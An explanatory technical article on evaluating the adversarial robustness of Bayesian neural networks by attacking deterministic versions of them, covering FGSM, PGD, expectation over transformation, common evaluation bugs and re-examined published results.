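# Checking a Bayesian neural network's adversarial robustness by attacking a deterministic version of it

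## Bayesian neural networks, adversarial attacks and the purpose of the check

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single values. To classify an image, it draws a set of weights at random, computes class probabilities, repeats this several times and averages the results. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that no such change exists. Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the input. In a BNN, that gradient is random because it depends on randomly drawn weights, and an attack may fail for that reason alone.

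One way to investigate such a failure is to remove the randomness by fixing the weights, attack the ordinary network that results, and see whether the inputs that fool it also fool the BNN. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) suggest this check in *Attacking Bayes*, which critically re-examines claims that BNNs inherently resist attack.

### The posterior and the averaged prediction

Training an ordinary network yields one setting of the weights, θ. Bayesian training starts from a prior p(θ), a distribution over weights that the modeller chooses before seeing any data, and updates it on the training data D by Bayes' rule:

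p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the training labels. The posterior p(θ | D) is the distribution over weights given the data. A posterior draw is one complete set of weights θₛ sampled from it. Once drawn, θₛ is fixed and defines an ordinary network that always returns the same output for the same input.

The BNN's prediction for an input x is an average over all possible weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. That average is an integral with no closed form for neural networks, so in practice one takes S posterior draws and averages their class probabilities:

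p(y | x) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, θₛ)

This is the averaged prediction. If three draws give the class "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the averaged prediction for "cat" is 0.6, even though one of the three networks would probably have chosen another class. Feng and colleagues used 100 draws to measure accuracy, and Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020) used 50 in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Another set of draws would give a slightly different average, with a sampling error that shrinks roughly as 1/√S, where S is the number of draws. A BNN's predictions therefore vary much more with a handful of draws than with a hundred.

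Some papers, including *Attacking Bayes*, call the averaged prediction the "posterior mean prediction". This mean of outputs is easy to confuse with the output of the posterior-mean network, a single network whose weights are the means of the posterior. The two predictions generally differ because a network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights.

### Inference methods

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network, because its normalising constant is an integral over all the weights. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) divides the approximation methods into those that sample and those that optimise. Four of these methods come up repeatedly in work on BNN robustness.

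Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a sampling method that produces draws one after another by simulating a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density. If it runs long enough, the draws come from the true posterior, but this takes an extreme amount of computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that a single draw can take tens of thousands of passes over the training data, and they spread the work over 512 specialised processors.

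Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) defines the mean-field family as Gaussians with a diagonal covariance matrix. Each weight therefore has its own mean and variance and varies independently of the others.

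Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units on each pass. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and treats each random pattern as a posterior draw.

Function-space variational inference also ends with a Gaussian over the weights, but fits it by comparing distributions over the functions that the weights produce (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*). This lets the modeller state in the prior how the outputs should behave, for instance that they should be uncertain far from the training data.

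These methods do not all produce the same predictions. Izmailov and colleagues found that a deep ensemble, which is a handful of ordinary networks trained separately, came closer to HMC's predictions than standard variational inference did. A robustness result for a BNN therefore applies to the network and the inference method together. From here on, "the posterior" means the approximation the network draws its weights from.

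### Adversarial examples, FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs that carry a small but deliberately worst-case perturbation. The usual formal statement is a constrained maximisation. Given an input x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the perturbation η that solves

maximise L(x + η, y) subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

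L is the loss, typically the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. The constraint prevents any single pixel from changing by more than ε, the perturbation radius. Other norms are possible (the L₂ norm limits the overall size of the change instead), and a robustness figure means little without both the norm and the radius. Feng and colleagues used the usual values of ε, which are 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.1 for the clothing images of FashionMNIST and 8/255 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack.

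The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method treats the loss as a linear function of the input. If the loss were linear, the worst perturbation within the limit would move every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, which is given by the sign of the gradient. Each pixel's change raises the loss only a little, but an image has many pixels, so the total increase can be large.

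A neural network is only roughly linear, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest point within the allowed radius of the original input.

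Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better. This is decent evidence for the networks they studied, but those networks were deterministic and every step followed the exact gradient, so it does not automatically carry over to a network whose gradient changes with each draw of its weights. Even for a deterministic network, PGD cannot prove robustness. The loss has many local maxima, and an attack that stops at a poor one leaves the input correctly classified although a successful perturbation may exist nearby. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make the measurement far too high.

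### What the attacker knows

Work on BNN robustness mostly assumes a white-box attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes such an attacker for a randomised classifier as one who knows the architecture, the weights, the details of any defence and the distribution of the randomness, but not the random values drawn at test time. For a BNN, this attacker knows the posterior and can sample from it freely, but does not know which samples the network will use for its prediction.

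An attacker who doesn't know the weight draws in advance needs a perturbation that also works on draws not used to make it, so a fair test of the attack uses fresh draws. If the attacker knew the draws, the target would be a fixed ensemble, which is an ordinary, if rather large, network.

These rules allow the attacker to use a deterministic version of the BNN, because anyone who can sample from the posterior can build one by fixing a few sampled sets of weights or by taking the mean of many. An adversarial example made this way counts as a white-box success if it lies within the stated radius and fools the original BNN.

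### Expectation over transformation

The standard way to attack a random model is expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* because adversarial images tend to lose their effect when photographed from another angle or in different light. EOT optimises the average effect over a distribution of random views, sampling new views during optimisation. They used it to design the texture of a 3D-printed turtle, and a standard image classifier classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

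The 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients applied the same idea to randomised defences. In a BNN, the weights are random. The gradient of an expectation equals the expectation of the gradient, so an attacker can estimate the gradient of the averaged prediction from samples. At each PGD step, the attacker takes K new posterior draws, averages their class probabilities, computes the loss of that average and follows its gradient. Feng and colleagues used ten draws per step and saw no need for more.

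The order of averaging and taking the loss makes a difference. Write pₖ for the probability that draw k gives to the correct class. There are two natural objectives:

loss of the average: −log( (1/K) Σₖ pₖ )

average of the losses: −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction, and note that for convex losses, such as cross-entropy, averaging the gradients of the individual draws' losses makes a weaker attack. Suppose three draws give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001. The averaged prediction is about 0.6, so the BNN still answers correctly. If the attacker pushes the third probability, which was already wrong, down to 0.00000001, the average of the losses rises by about 3, but the averaged prediction falls by only 0.00003. Published work uses the name EOT for both objectives (the turtle experiment averaged log-probabilities),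 so a reader needs to check a paper's formula to know which one it used.

With ten draws per step, EOT gives the attacker a noisy estimate of the gradient, and the noise changes at every step. More draws reduce the noise but increase computing time proportionally. If the attacker keeps the same draws throughout, the noise disappears because every step works on the same function, but that function only approximates the BNN.

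### The fifth recommendation

Feng and colleagues end their review of earlier robustness claims with seven recommendations for evaluating BNNs. The first four concern the soundness of the attack:

1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction.
2. Make sure that the code does not apply the softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, twice.
3. Freeze the normalisation layers but leave dropout and other random components on.
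4. Watch the gradients during the attack, since they should not vanish.

The fifth recommendation applies to a model that still looks robust after the earlier steps. The evaluator should first increase the radius to see whether the model breaks. If it does, the next step is to look for obfuscated gradients, which are too poor to guide an attack even though adversarial examples exist. If the model remains robust, the evaluator should attack "a deterministic network using the parameters from the posterior or several fixed samples". The sixth recommendation is to use AutoAttack, a standardised set of stronger attacks, when PGD fails. The seventh is to design attacks for the particular system, such as attacks on its uncertainty estimates as well as its accuracy.

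So the check comes after looking for bugs and before using more elaborate tools. Feng and colleagues describe it in a single sentence and give no procedure. They don't say whether "the parameters from the posterior" are the posterior means or one draw, how many fixed samples are enough, whether to average them or attack them one at a time, or what the evaluator should conclude if the attack succeeds on the deterministic network but not on the BNN. They had little need to settle these points in their main experiments, where ordinary PGD with EOT brought the accuracy of every BNN below 7 per cent. Däubener and colleagues had already used the posterior-mean network in 2020 to attack BNNs with little computation.

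### Why a failed attack needs a second look

It was reasonable to hope that BNNs would be robust, because posterior draws can disagree about an unfamiliar input, and this disagreement (epistemic uncertainty) might reveal that something is wrong with the input. Several papers reported such robustness, and others built on those reports, but Feng and colleagues traced the results they re-examined to attacks that failed because they were flawed.

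Better attacks have also broken ordinary defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 as robust to white-box attacks. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and better attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. They identified randomness as one cause of obfuscated gradients, because an attacker who samples it only once estimates the true gradient incorrectly.

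They also point out that a defender has to show that no attack can work, because one working attack refutes a claim of robustness. A single failed run of PGD on a BNN is therefore very weak evidence of robustness, and weaker still if the evaluator has not ruled out that the random weights made the gradient unreliable. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, still describe the adversarial robustness of Bayesian models as largely unexplored, and observe that most evaluations use standard attacks such as FGSM and PGD, aimed at the mean prediction.

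## How a random network can look more robust than it is

A PGD attack on a BNN can miss adversarial examples that exist. Researchers have traced such failures to five faults: a gradient too noisy to follow, an objective based on the wrong average, code that applies softmax twice, outputs so confident that the gradient is zero, and bad attack settings. Removing the randomness fixes only some of these, so it helps to identify the fault before building a deterministic version.

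### Noisy gradients

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and there is one entry per pixel value. Suppose that one entry averages 0.1 over the posterior but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1. The true sign is positive, so the attacker should raise that pixel. Averaging K draws cuts the standard deviation of the estimate to 1/√K. If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, its sign is right with probability

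P(correct sign) = Φ(0.1 · √K)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 54 per cent with one draw, 62 per cent with ten and 84 per cent with a hundred. An attacker who uses one draw is barely doing better than tossing a coin for each pixel.

PGD's many steps average away only part of the noise, because the perturbation cannot grow beyond the radius ε. Suppose each step moves a pixel by a tenth of ε and the projection stops it at ±ε. The pixel drifts towards +ε, but steps with the wrong sign keep moving it back. If the average gradient doesn't change along the way, the pixel's long-run average position is about 0.50ε with one draw per step, 0.85ε with ten and 0.98ε with a hundred. More draws per step or shorter steps would raise these averages, but running the attack for longer would not.

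Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, measured the effect on a published defence. Adv-BNN (Liu et al., 2018) is a BNN trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. Liu and colleagues had tested it with a PGD attack that took one new random draw at each step. Zimmermann used their released models for STL-10, a set of colour photographs, and compared that attack with one that averaged the gradient over several draws at each step. Both attacks ran for 150 steps, and the BNN averaged 40 draws for each prediction. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

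| Network | Clean images | One draw, radius 0.035 | Averaged, radius 0.035 | One draw, radius 0.07 | Averaged, radius 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN, trained with averaged gradients | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |
| Ordinary network, adversarially trained | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |

(The ordinary network has no randomness, so a single PGD figure suffices at each radius.)

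Under the one-draw attack, Adv-BNN beats the ordinary network by 7 points at the smaller radius and by 10 at the larger. With averaged gradients, its lead disappears at the smaller radius, and it trails by 2 points at the larger. This is partly because Zimmermann had tuned the ordinary network's training and obtained a stronger baseline than Liu and colleagues reported. But the fall in Adv-BNN's own accuracy does not depend on the baseline. Zimmermann also found that attacks with more than 150 steps were no more successful, which fits the arithmetic above.

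The evidence covers one dataset, since problems in the published code kept Zimmermann from testing the others.

### Raising the wrong average

Averaging the gradients of separate draws reduces noise, but an attack that follows this gradient raises the average of the draws' losses, which is the weaker of the two EOT objectives. Suppose three draws assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 to the correct class. Their average loss is 2.37, slightly worse than the 2.30 from guessing uniformly among ten classes, but the averaged prediction still gives the correct class a probability of 0.60, which is a loss of only 0.51.

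The two objectives also push the input in different directions. Write ℓₖ = −log pₖ for the loss of draw k. Then

gradient of the average of the losses = (1/K) Σₖ ∇ℓₖ

gradient of the loss of the average = Σₖ wₖ ∇ℓₖ, where wₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

In the example, the weights wₖ are about 0.50, 0.50 and 0.0006, so an attack on the loss of the average works almost entirely on the two draws that are still right. Averaging the losses instead gives each draw a weight of one third. The third draw, which is already wrong, also has the largest gradient, because the slope of ℓₖ with respect to the correct class's logit (its raw score before the softmax) has size 1 − pₖ, which is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.999 here. If the logits of all three draws respond equally strongly to the input, the third draw supplies 83 per cent of the total gradient under the average of the losses, compared with less than 1 per cent under the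 loss of the average.

The attacker then uses most of the perturbation on a network that already gives the wrong answer. A sign of this is that the loss keeps rising while accuracy hardly changes. Zimmermann's improved attack also averages gradients, so even the lower figures for Adv-BNN may overstate its robustness.

### A second softmax and saturated outputs

Ordinary classifiers usually output logits, and attack libraries apply the softmax when they compute the cross-entropy. A BNN has to apply the softmax to each draw before averaging, so it outputs probabilities. If an evaluator passes these to a standard library, the library applies the softmax again. With two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.73 and 0.27. With ten classes, the second softmax always gives the correct class a probability between 0.085 and 0.23. The loss therefore stays between 1.46 and 2.46 whatever the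 attacker does to the image, which makes the error easy to recognise.

Feng and colleagues found the double softmax in the code of every earlier paper they re-examined. They say it weakens attacks by making the class probabilities more uniform, but it is hard to judge how much harm it does alone. With two classes, it shrinks the gradient without changing any of its signs, so FGSM would produce the same image in exact arithmetic. With more classes, it also changes the gradient's direction somewhat. A smaller gradient is also more easily lost to rounding. Removing the softmax from the loss fixes the problem. Passing the library the logarithms of the averaged probabilities also works, because the softmax turns them back into the probabilities.

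Rounding becomes a serious problem when a network is extremely confident. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the correct class leads by 20 in the logits, 1 − p is about 0.000000002. Above a lead of roughly 104, it is smaller than the smallest positive single-precision number, so the computer stores zero. Once the output is saturated in this way, FGSM leaves the image unchanged and PGD never moves from its starting point, because the sign of zero is zero.

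Dividing the logits by a constant during the attack restores the gradient. Dividing by 100, for example, reduces a lead of 200 to 2, for which 1 − p is 0.12. This leaves each draw's top class unchanged but changes how much the more confident draws count in the average. The rescaled BNN is therefore a different function, and an example that fools it must be tested again on the original. Examples found by attacking the deterministic version also need this second test.

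### The disputed MNIST results

Several of these faults came together in one influential set of experiments. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that the expected gradient vanishes in an idealised limit, and then attacked BNNs of ordinary size. They used 500 images, a radius of 0.1 and gradients averaged over 250 draws, with 15 steps for PGD. For comparison, they also ran an attack that ignored the gradient and shifted every pixel by +ε or −ε at random. These are the accuracies they reported, in per cent:

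| Dataset and inference method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| FashionMNIST, variational inference | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, random signs did more damage than PGD. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that vanishing gradients had made the attacks ineffective. That is a reasonable reading, but the same figures are also evidence against robustness. On MNIST with HMC, the BNN misclassified 15 per cent of the images under random signs and 3 per cent under PGD. So for at least 12 per cent of the images, PGD failed where a random perturbation within the radius succeeded. PGD also did less damage than the single step of FGSM in three of the four rows, which should not happen when PGD is working.

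Feng and colleagues found that the code averaged the gradients of separate draws and applied the softmax twice. The networks' logits were also so large that the gradient was zero for a large share of the images. They instead attacked the loss of the averaged prediction, removed the extra softmax and divided the logits by 100 while building the perturbations, then tested the resulting images on the unscaled networks. Under PGD, the HMC network's accuracy was 2.19 per cent, compared with 97.0 per cent in the original paper, and the variational network's was 0.07 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent. Even FGSM reduced the HMC network's accuracy to 11.62 per cent, though the variational network's was 51.45 per cent.

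The numbers in each pair are not directly comparable. Feng and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps, so some of the drop comes from allowing a perturbation three times as large. Their result shows that the networks have almost no robustness at 0.3, the usual radius for MNIST, but they give no corrected figure for 0.1.

The code that Wicker and colleagues (2021) released for a different BNN defence also had the double softmax and the averaged gradients. It measured an HMC network's robust accuracy on FashionMNIST as 40 per cent at a radius of 0.1. Feng and colleagues say that fixing the errors would lower this to about 6 per cent.

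*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) extended the original work. A revised version from February 2024 has new MNIST results at the original radius of 0.1, for networks with one hidden layer and with gradients averaged over 50 draws. PGD lowered accuracy from 91.4 to 86.4 per cent for the HMC network, from 97.4 to 50.8 for the variational network and from 98.4 to 33.4 for an ordinary network. The variational network's 50.8 per cent is far below the 93.8 per cent reported in 2020, although the architecture differs. The journal version appeared under the same title in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2025.

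The 2024 revision does not address the criticism. It does not mention *Attacking Bayes*, which Feng and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that year, and its attack still averages the gradients of separate draws. The revision adds a test with ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the output changes. BNNs were again more robust than ordinary networks. This is some evidence, though not strong, that their robustness is more than a coding error, because a saturated output does not respond to small changes in the input either.

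An HMC network that loses only 5 points at a radius of 0.1 may have some real robustness at that radius. Testing this would require attacking the loss of the averaged prediction, with the logits rescaled if they are large. Feng and colleagues tested their own networks over a range of smaller radii and saw no marked advantage for BNNs, but their results at those radii depended heavily on random seeds and training settings.

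### Bad settings and attacks on the wrong network

Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021) added a penalty to BNN training, intended to make the network more robust. Feng and colleagues checked the evaluation code and found that it computed each gradient on one random draw and used an enormous PGD step size. Feng and colleagues give the step as 10,000 in their text and 100,000 in the code they reprint, but the effect is the same when the radius ε is below 1. The projection cuts every step back to the radius, so each pixel's perturbation becomes +ε or −ε. Its final value depends only on the sign of the last noisy gradient, and the earlier steps hardly matter.

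The corrected attack used the averaged prediction, a single softmax and a step of one tenth of the radius. The MNIST accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Radius | Evaluation | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Original | 44.23 | 11.38 |
| 0.16 | Corrected | 24.04 | 4.22 |
| 0.3 | Original | 25.30 | 3.64 |
| 0.3 | Corrected | 8.63 | 0.04 |

The results table labels the second row 0.10, but the appendix describes both the original and the corrected run at 0.16, the radius for which Zhang and colleagues claimed the largest benefit. The appendix is probably right, though the drop would be even more striking if the radius was 0.10. Either way, the flawed PGD attack had already reduced accuracy to about 11 per cent, so the fix removed a small amount of apparent robustness here, compared with near-total immunity in the networks of Carbone and colleagues.

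Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, made a different mistake by listing PGD as a white-box attack when it never used the BNNs' weights. They trained an ordinary network on German traffic signs, built adversarial examples on it and showed those images to separately trained BNNs with a matching architecture. At a radius of 0.10, PGD left the ordinary network with 2.4 per cent accuracy and the BNNs with 73 to 79 per cent. On satellite images of aircraft, the same procedure left the BNNs with only 21 to 28 per cent. Both experiments measured transfer from a separately trained network, and a white-box attacker could do much more.

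PGD also changed the traffic sign images by much less than the radius allowed. The largest change to a pixel averaged 0.056 at a radius of 0.10 and 0.061 at a radius of 0.15, which suggests that the steps were too few or too short.

A deterministic network can therefore be a poor stand-in for a BNN. Feng and colleagues recommend attacking a deterministic network whose weights come from the BNN's own posterior. This should make the attacks more likely to transfer to the BNN, but a failed transfer could still be mistaken for robustness.

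### What a sound attack on the random network achieves

Feng and colleagues also trained new BNNs and attacked them in a way that avoided these faults, using 40 steps of PGD with ten draws per step. The table gives their results for a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST and for the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each cell lists accuracy in per cent on clean images, under FGSM and under PGD.

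| Inference method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FashionMNIST, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26 / 21.44 / 0.57 | 92.33 / 32.79 / 6.73 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39 / 10.19 / 0.52 | 93.04 / 18.45 / 5.37 | 94.12 / 26.45 / 4.23 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 99.21 / 2.60 / 0.64 | 92.58 / 13.95 / 5.50 | 94.75 / 37.17 / 5.25 |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.27 / 41.94 / 0.60 | 92.58 / 23.93 / 5.45 | 93.48 / 43.85 / 5.18 |
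| Ordinary network | 99.34 / 37.18 / 1.10 | 92.27 / 34.73 / 8.02 | 93.46 / 23.95 / 4.74 |

PGD broke every BNN about as thoroughly as it broke the ordinary network, and on MNIST and FashionMNIST the ordinary network kept slightly more of its accuracy. Testing with only a weak attack such as FGSM can be misleading. On MNIST, the four BNNs' accuracy under FGSM ranges from 2.60 to 41.94 per cent, which would put function-space variational inference far ahead, but under PGD all four are below 1 per cent. HMC is the least tested method because it needs so much computation that it was run only on a network with about 100,000 parameters, so the robustness of larger HMC networks is still unknown.

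Since ten draws per step were enough for all of these networks, an evaluator should begin with a sound attack on the random network and then use the deterministic check on BNNs that survive it. The deterministic check also takes less computation. A 40-step attack needs 40 gradient computations per image on a single fixed network, compared with 400 on a random network with ten draws per step. Däubener and colleagues point out that the extra computation is manageable for an attacker who needs only one adversarial example, but adds up for a defender who has to evaluate several models or generate adversarial examples throughout training. An evaluator can reasonably try a deterministic version early to save computation, but should still run the stochastic attack.

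### Signs that call for the check

The clearest warning sign is accuracy that stays high as the radius grows. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than always giving the same answer, which is right 10 per cent of the time for ten equally common classes. If measured accuracy is well above that at this radius, the attack is failing and the result is not evidence of robustness.

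Gradients close to zero are another sign, but they have two possible causes that call for different remedies. The evaluator can tell them apart by computing the gradient for individual draws as well as for the average:

- If single draws have sizeable gradients and the average is tiny, the draws are cancelling one another. Carbone and colleagues saw this pattern in the example images they examined. Fixing the weights helps here, because one draw has no others to cancel it.
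- If single draws also have gradients near zero, their outputs are saturated. A deterministic version built from the same weights will probably be saturated too, so the evaluator should rescale the logits first.

Feng and colleagues re-examined a Monte Carlo dropout network that Smith and Gal (2018) had trained to tell cats from dogs. The gradients shrank during a 40-step attack with ten draws per step, so the researchers attacked the same network with dropout switched off and used the resulting perturbations as the starting point for an attack on the random network.

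An evaluator can also easily run the random-sign attack of Carbone and colleagues, which PGD should beat by a wide margin, and repeat PGD with more draws per step. If accuracy keeps falling as the number of draws increases, noise is still limiting the attack.

The table sets out what removing the randomness does for each fault.

| Fault | Typical symptom | Does removing the randomness cure it? |
|---|---|---|
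| Noisy gradients, including one draw per step | Accuracy keeps falling as the attacker uses more draws | Yes. Every step follows the exact gradient of a fixed function. |
| Average of the losses | The loss climbs while the predicted class stays right | Yes for a single network, where the two objectives are the same. A fixed ensemble still needs the loss of the averaged prediction. |
| Double softmax | The loss stays within a narrow band | Only if the new network passes logits to the attack. |
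| Saturated outputs | Individual draws have gradients of zero | No. The evaluator has to rescale the logits. |
| Bad step size | PGD is no stronger than FGSM, or uses little of the radius | No. The evaluator has to change the setting. |

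## Building the deterministic version

An evaluator can take the randomness out of a BNN by setting every weight to its posterior mean, by keeping one posterior draw, or by keeping several draws and averaging their class probabilities. The shape of the posterior mostly determines how closely the resulting network resembles the BNN, so the right choice varies with the inference method.

A fixed ensemble is closest to the BNN because it predicts in the same way but uses the same draws every time. However, each attack step needs a gradient from every draw in the ensemble, while the posterior-mean network and the single draw need only one gradient per step. A single draw is a network that the BNN could sample, but it leaves out what the other draws would contribute. The posterior-mean network reflects the whole posterior, but it can be a very poor classifier.

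### Why the mean weights can fail

Averaging weights only makes sense if the draws are variations on one solution. Take a network with one hidden unit and two weights, f(x) = v · tanh(wx). Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the sign of both weights leaves the function unchanged:

(w, v) = (2, 1) gives f(x) = tanh(2x)

(w, v) = (−2, −1) gives f(x) = −tanh(−2x) = tanh(2x)

The two settings fit the training data equally well and have the same density under a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so the posterior has two equally high peaks, or modes. The mean of the two settings is (0, 0), which gives f(x) = 0 for every input. At x = 0.5, both settings output 0.76, so their average output is also 0.76, while the posterior-mean network outputs 0.

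Larger networks have many more modes of this kind. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the number of equivalent modes therefore grows factorially with the number of neurons. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, a number with 1,167 digits. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) gives a two-weight example, small enough to compute the posterior exactly, with equivalent modes at (α, −α) and (−α, α), whose midpoint is again (0, 0).

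Using the posterior mean as the deterministic network's weights is a problem only if the approximate posterior covers more than one mode. Mean-field variational inference fits a single Gaussian, which usually settles around one mode, so its mean is normally a working network. HMC can sample from several modes. Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2024) compared the two methods on MNIST in *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, using a network with one hidden layer of 512 units. The averaged prediction of 1,000 HMC draws was right on 98.43 per cent of test images, but the network at the mean of those draws was right on only 28.06 per cent. With variational inference, the figures were 98.11 and 98.04 per cent.

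Xiao and colleagues then reordered the hidden units of each HMC draw to match a reference draw as closely as possible, and averaged the draws again. Accuracy rose to 92.25 per cent, so most of the loss from averaging came from differences in the order of hidden units. The realigned mean network is still 6 points less accurate than the BNN, and an evaluator who has the draws can use them instead of their mean.

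### Differences that remain with a single mode

Even when the posterior has only one mode, the output at the mean weights differs from the mean output. Suppose a classifier gives the probability σ(wx), where σ is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the posterior for w is a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. For x = 1:

output at the mean weight: σ(2) = 0.88

mean output: E[σ(w)] ≈ 0.78

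The sigmoid flattens out near 1, so draws above the mean raise the output only a little, while draws below the mean lower it a lot. The posterior-mean network is therefore more confident than the BNN here, though both give the same label.

With a hidden layer, the predicted label can change too. Suppose the logit is 6 · max(0, w) − 1, where w has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the mean weight, the probability is σ(−1) = 0.27, so the posterior-mean network predicts "no". The half of the draws with negative w also give 0.27, but the other half average about 0.83. The averaged prediction is therefore about 0.55, and the BNN predicts "yes".

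In trained networks the effect on accuracy is usually small. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) tests IVON, a variational method that takes about as much computation as ordinary training, both at the learned means and by averaging over 64 draws. *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison with ten draws, after fine-tuning the language model Llama-2 7B on six sets of commonsense questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes the MNIST results of Xiao and colleagues.

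| Data and network | Inference method | Averaged prediction | Network at the mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | IVON | 77.46 | 77.30 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | IVON | 62.68 | 62.41 |
| TinyImageNet, PreResNet-110 | IVON | 61.25 | 60.85 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | IVON | 75.14 | 74.51 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-110 | IVON | 75.81 | 75.23 |
| Six question sets, Llama-2 7B | IVON | 77.8 | 78.9 |
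| MNIST, one hidden layer | Variational inference | 98.11 | 98.04 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Deep ensemble of five | 98.66 | 86.40 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | HMC | 98.43 | 28.06 |

On the five image tasks with IVON, the posterior-mean network scores at most 0.63 points below the averaged prediction. On Llama-2 it does better than the average, by 3.6 points on one of the six question sets. Cong and colleagues suspect that ten draws were too few for averaging to show its full benefit.

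The two predictions have nearly the same accuracy but differ more in confidence. Expected calibration error measures the typical gap between a classifier's confidence and its actual accuracy. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it was 0.152 at the mean weights and 0.021 with 64 draws, probably because of the overconfidence described in the sigmoid example. For an attacker, this means the posterior-mean network may saturate sooner than the BNN.

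### Choosing a version for each inference method

For mean-field variational inference, the posterior-mean network is the natural first choice, and the means are already among the trained parameters. Däubener and colleagues built their deterministic network from these means, and the same construction works for function-space variational inference.

With Monte Carlo dropout, the evaluator switches dropout off, as in ordinary testing, and makes sure the activations are scaled correctly. Suppose dropout removes half the units at random and a unit outputs 3 when it is active. Under the original convention, the next layer receives 1.5 on average, so the evaluator must halve the outgoing weights when switching dropout off. Most current libraries double the surviving activations while dropout is on, so the average is already 3 and the weights need no change. Halving them anyway would put every later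 layer on the wrong scale.

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights of an ordinary trained network, with a spread that depends on how sharply the loss curves there. The Gaussian is centred on the trained weights, so the trained network is already the deterministic version. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) introduced SWAG, which averages the weights that a training run passes through and centres a Gaussian on that average. The evaluator uses the average weights for the deterministic version, with one adjustment to the normalisation layers, described below.

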